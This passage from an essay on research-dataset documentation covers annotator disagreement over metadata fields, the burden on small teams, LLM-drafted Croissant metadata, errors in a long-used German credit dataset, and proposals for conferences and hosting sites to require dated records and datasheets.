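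Even people who are trying answer ambiguous questions poorly. Arda and colleagues had annotators check the "publisher" field, and the annotators disagreed about whether it meant the site hosting the data, the conference or the authors' institution. Agreement was also low on the fields for preprocessing and for the analysis of annotations, which are among the most important for understanding how a dataset was built. If trained annotators can't agree on whether such a field is filled in correctly, busy reviewers probably can't either.

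Documentation also takes time, and small teams have less of it. Hutchinson and colleagues' five documents each need an owner and contributions from people such as reviewers, domain experts and testers. A doctoral student with two helpers would have to fill most of these roles. The templates are flexible, but Hutchinson and colleagues are strict about maintenance. They argue that a team should not create a dataset if it lacks the resources to maintain it and can't accept the risks of leaving it unmaintained.

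So far, the main burden at NeurIPS seems to have been technical. In the 2025 survey, 82% of authors had no trouble with hosting, and the 16% who did mostly mentioned datasets of a terabyte or more, upload limits and unreliable websites near the deadline. Small teams seldom have a terabyte of data. The RAI fields need more thought and writing, although the diary in the gardening example would have taken a few minutes. NeurIPS has published no survey since those fields became compulsory.

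Language models can reduce the work of documentation. Arda and colleagues released a tool that drafts all 30 Croissant fields from a paper. The best model they ranked, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.71 out of 1 and left only 2.4% of the documented RAI fields blank, so its drafts are a useful start for authors who check them. But the tool can only collect what the authors have written. If the paper doesn't give the reason for a filter, an accurate draft will omit it, and an inaccurate draft might include a plausible but made-up reason.

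A more serious objection is that authors write most of this documentation after the work is done. Vanschoren and colleagues recommend completing the metadata as early as possible. ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to read its checklist early because it may improve how they do the research, but a conference can't easily tell whether authors followed either recommendation.

Late documentation can still be worth having, but it is harder to get right. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of German bank customers that researchers have used since 1994 to predict who will repay a loan. Its documentation had mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight variables. For instance, the code for renting a home was labeled as owning one. A researcher named Groemping found the original papers, worked out the correct codes and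 donated a corrected version in 2019, after many studies had already used the faulty one.

Conferences could reduce the problem by asking for dated records, such as a diary or the history of an issue tracker, instead of a new document. A team can't easily fake months of notes just before a deadline. Some teams would object to publishing their mistakes, and some notes would contain private information about annotators, so conferences might have to accept excerpts. No major machine-learning conference seems to have tried this.

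The last objection is that the strictest rules apply to dataset papers, which already tend to describe their data more fully, and not to methods papers. This is largely true at NeurIPS. It is less true at the ACL conferences, where the checklist covers any paper with new data, though it has no question about the reasons for choosing sources and filters.

Longjohn and colleagues suggest that sites hosting datasets could require each upload to come with a datasheet or a paper introducing the dataset, and the name of a person who will answer questions. A methods paper that released its data on such a site would then need the same documentation as a dataset paper, even if the two were submitted to different tracks. Authors who disliked the rule could instead use a general repository that prefers to provide only storage, such as Zenodo.

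Hosting rules don't apply to data that never leaves a company or laboratory. The conference checklist is the only form researchers have to fill in for those datasets. To get them documented, NeurIPS would have to stop accepting "not applicable" from teams that built a dataset but didn't release it.
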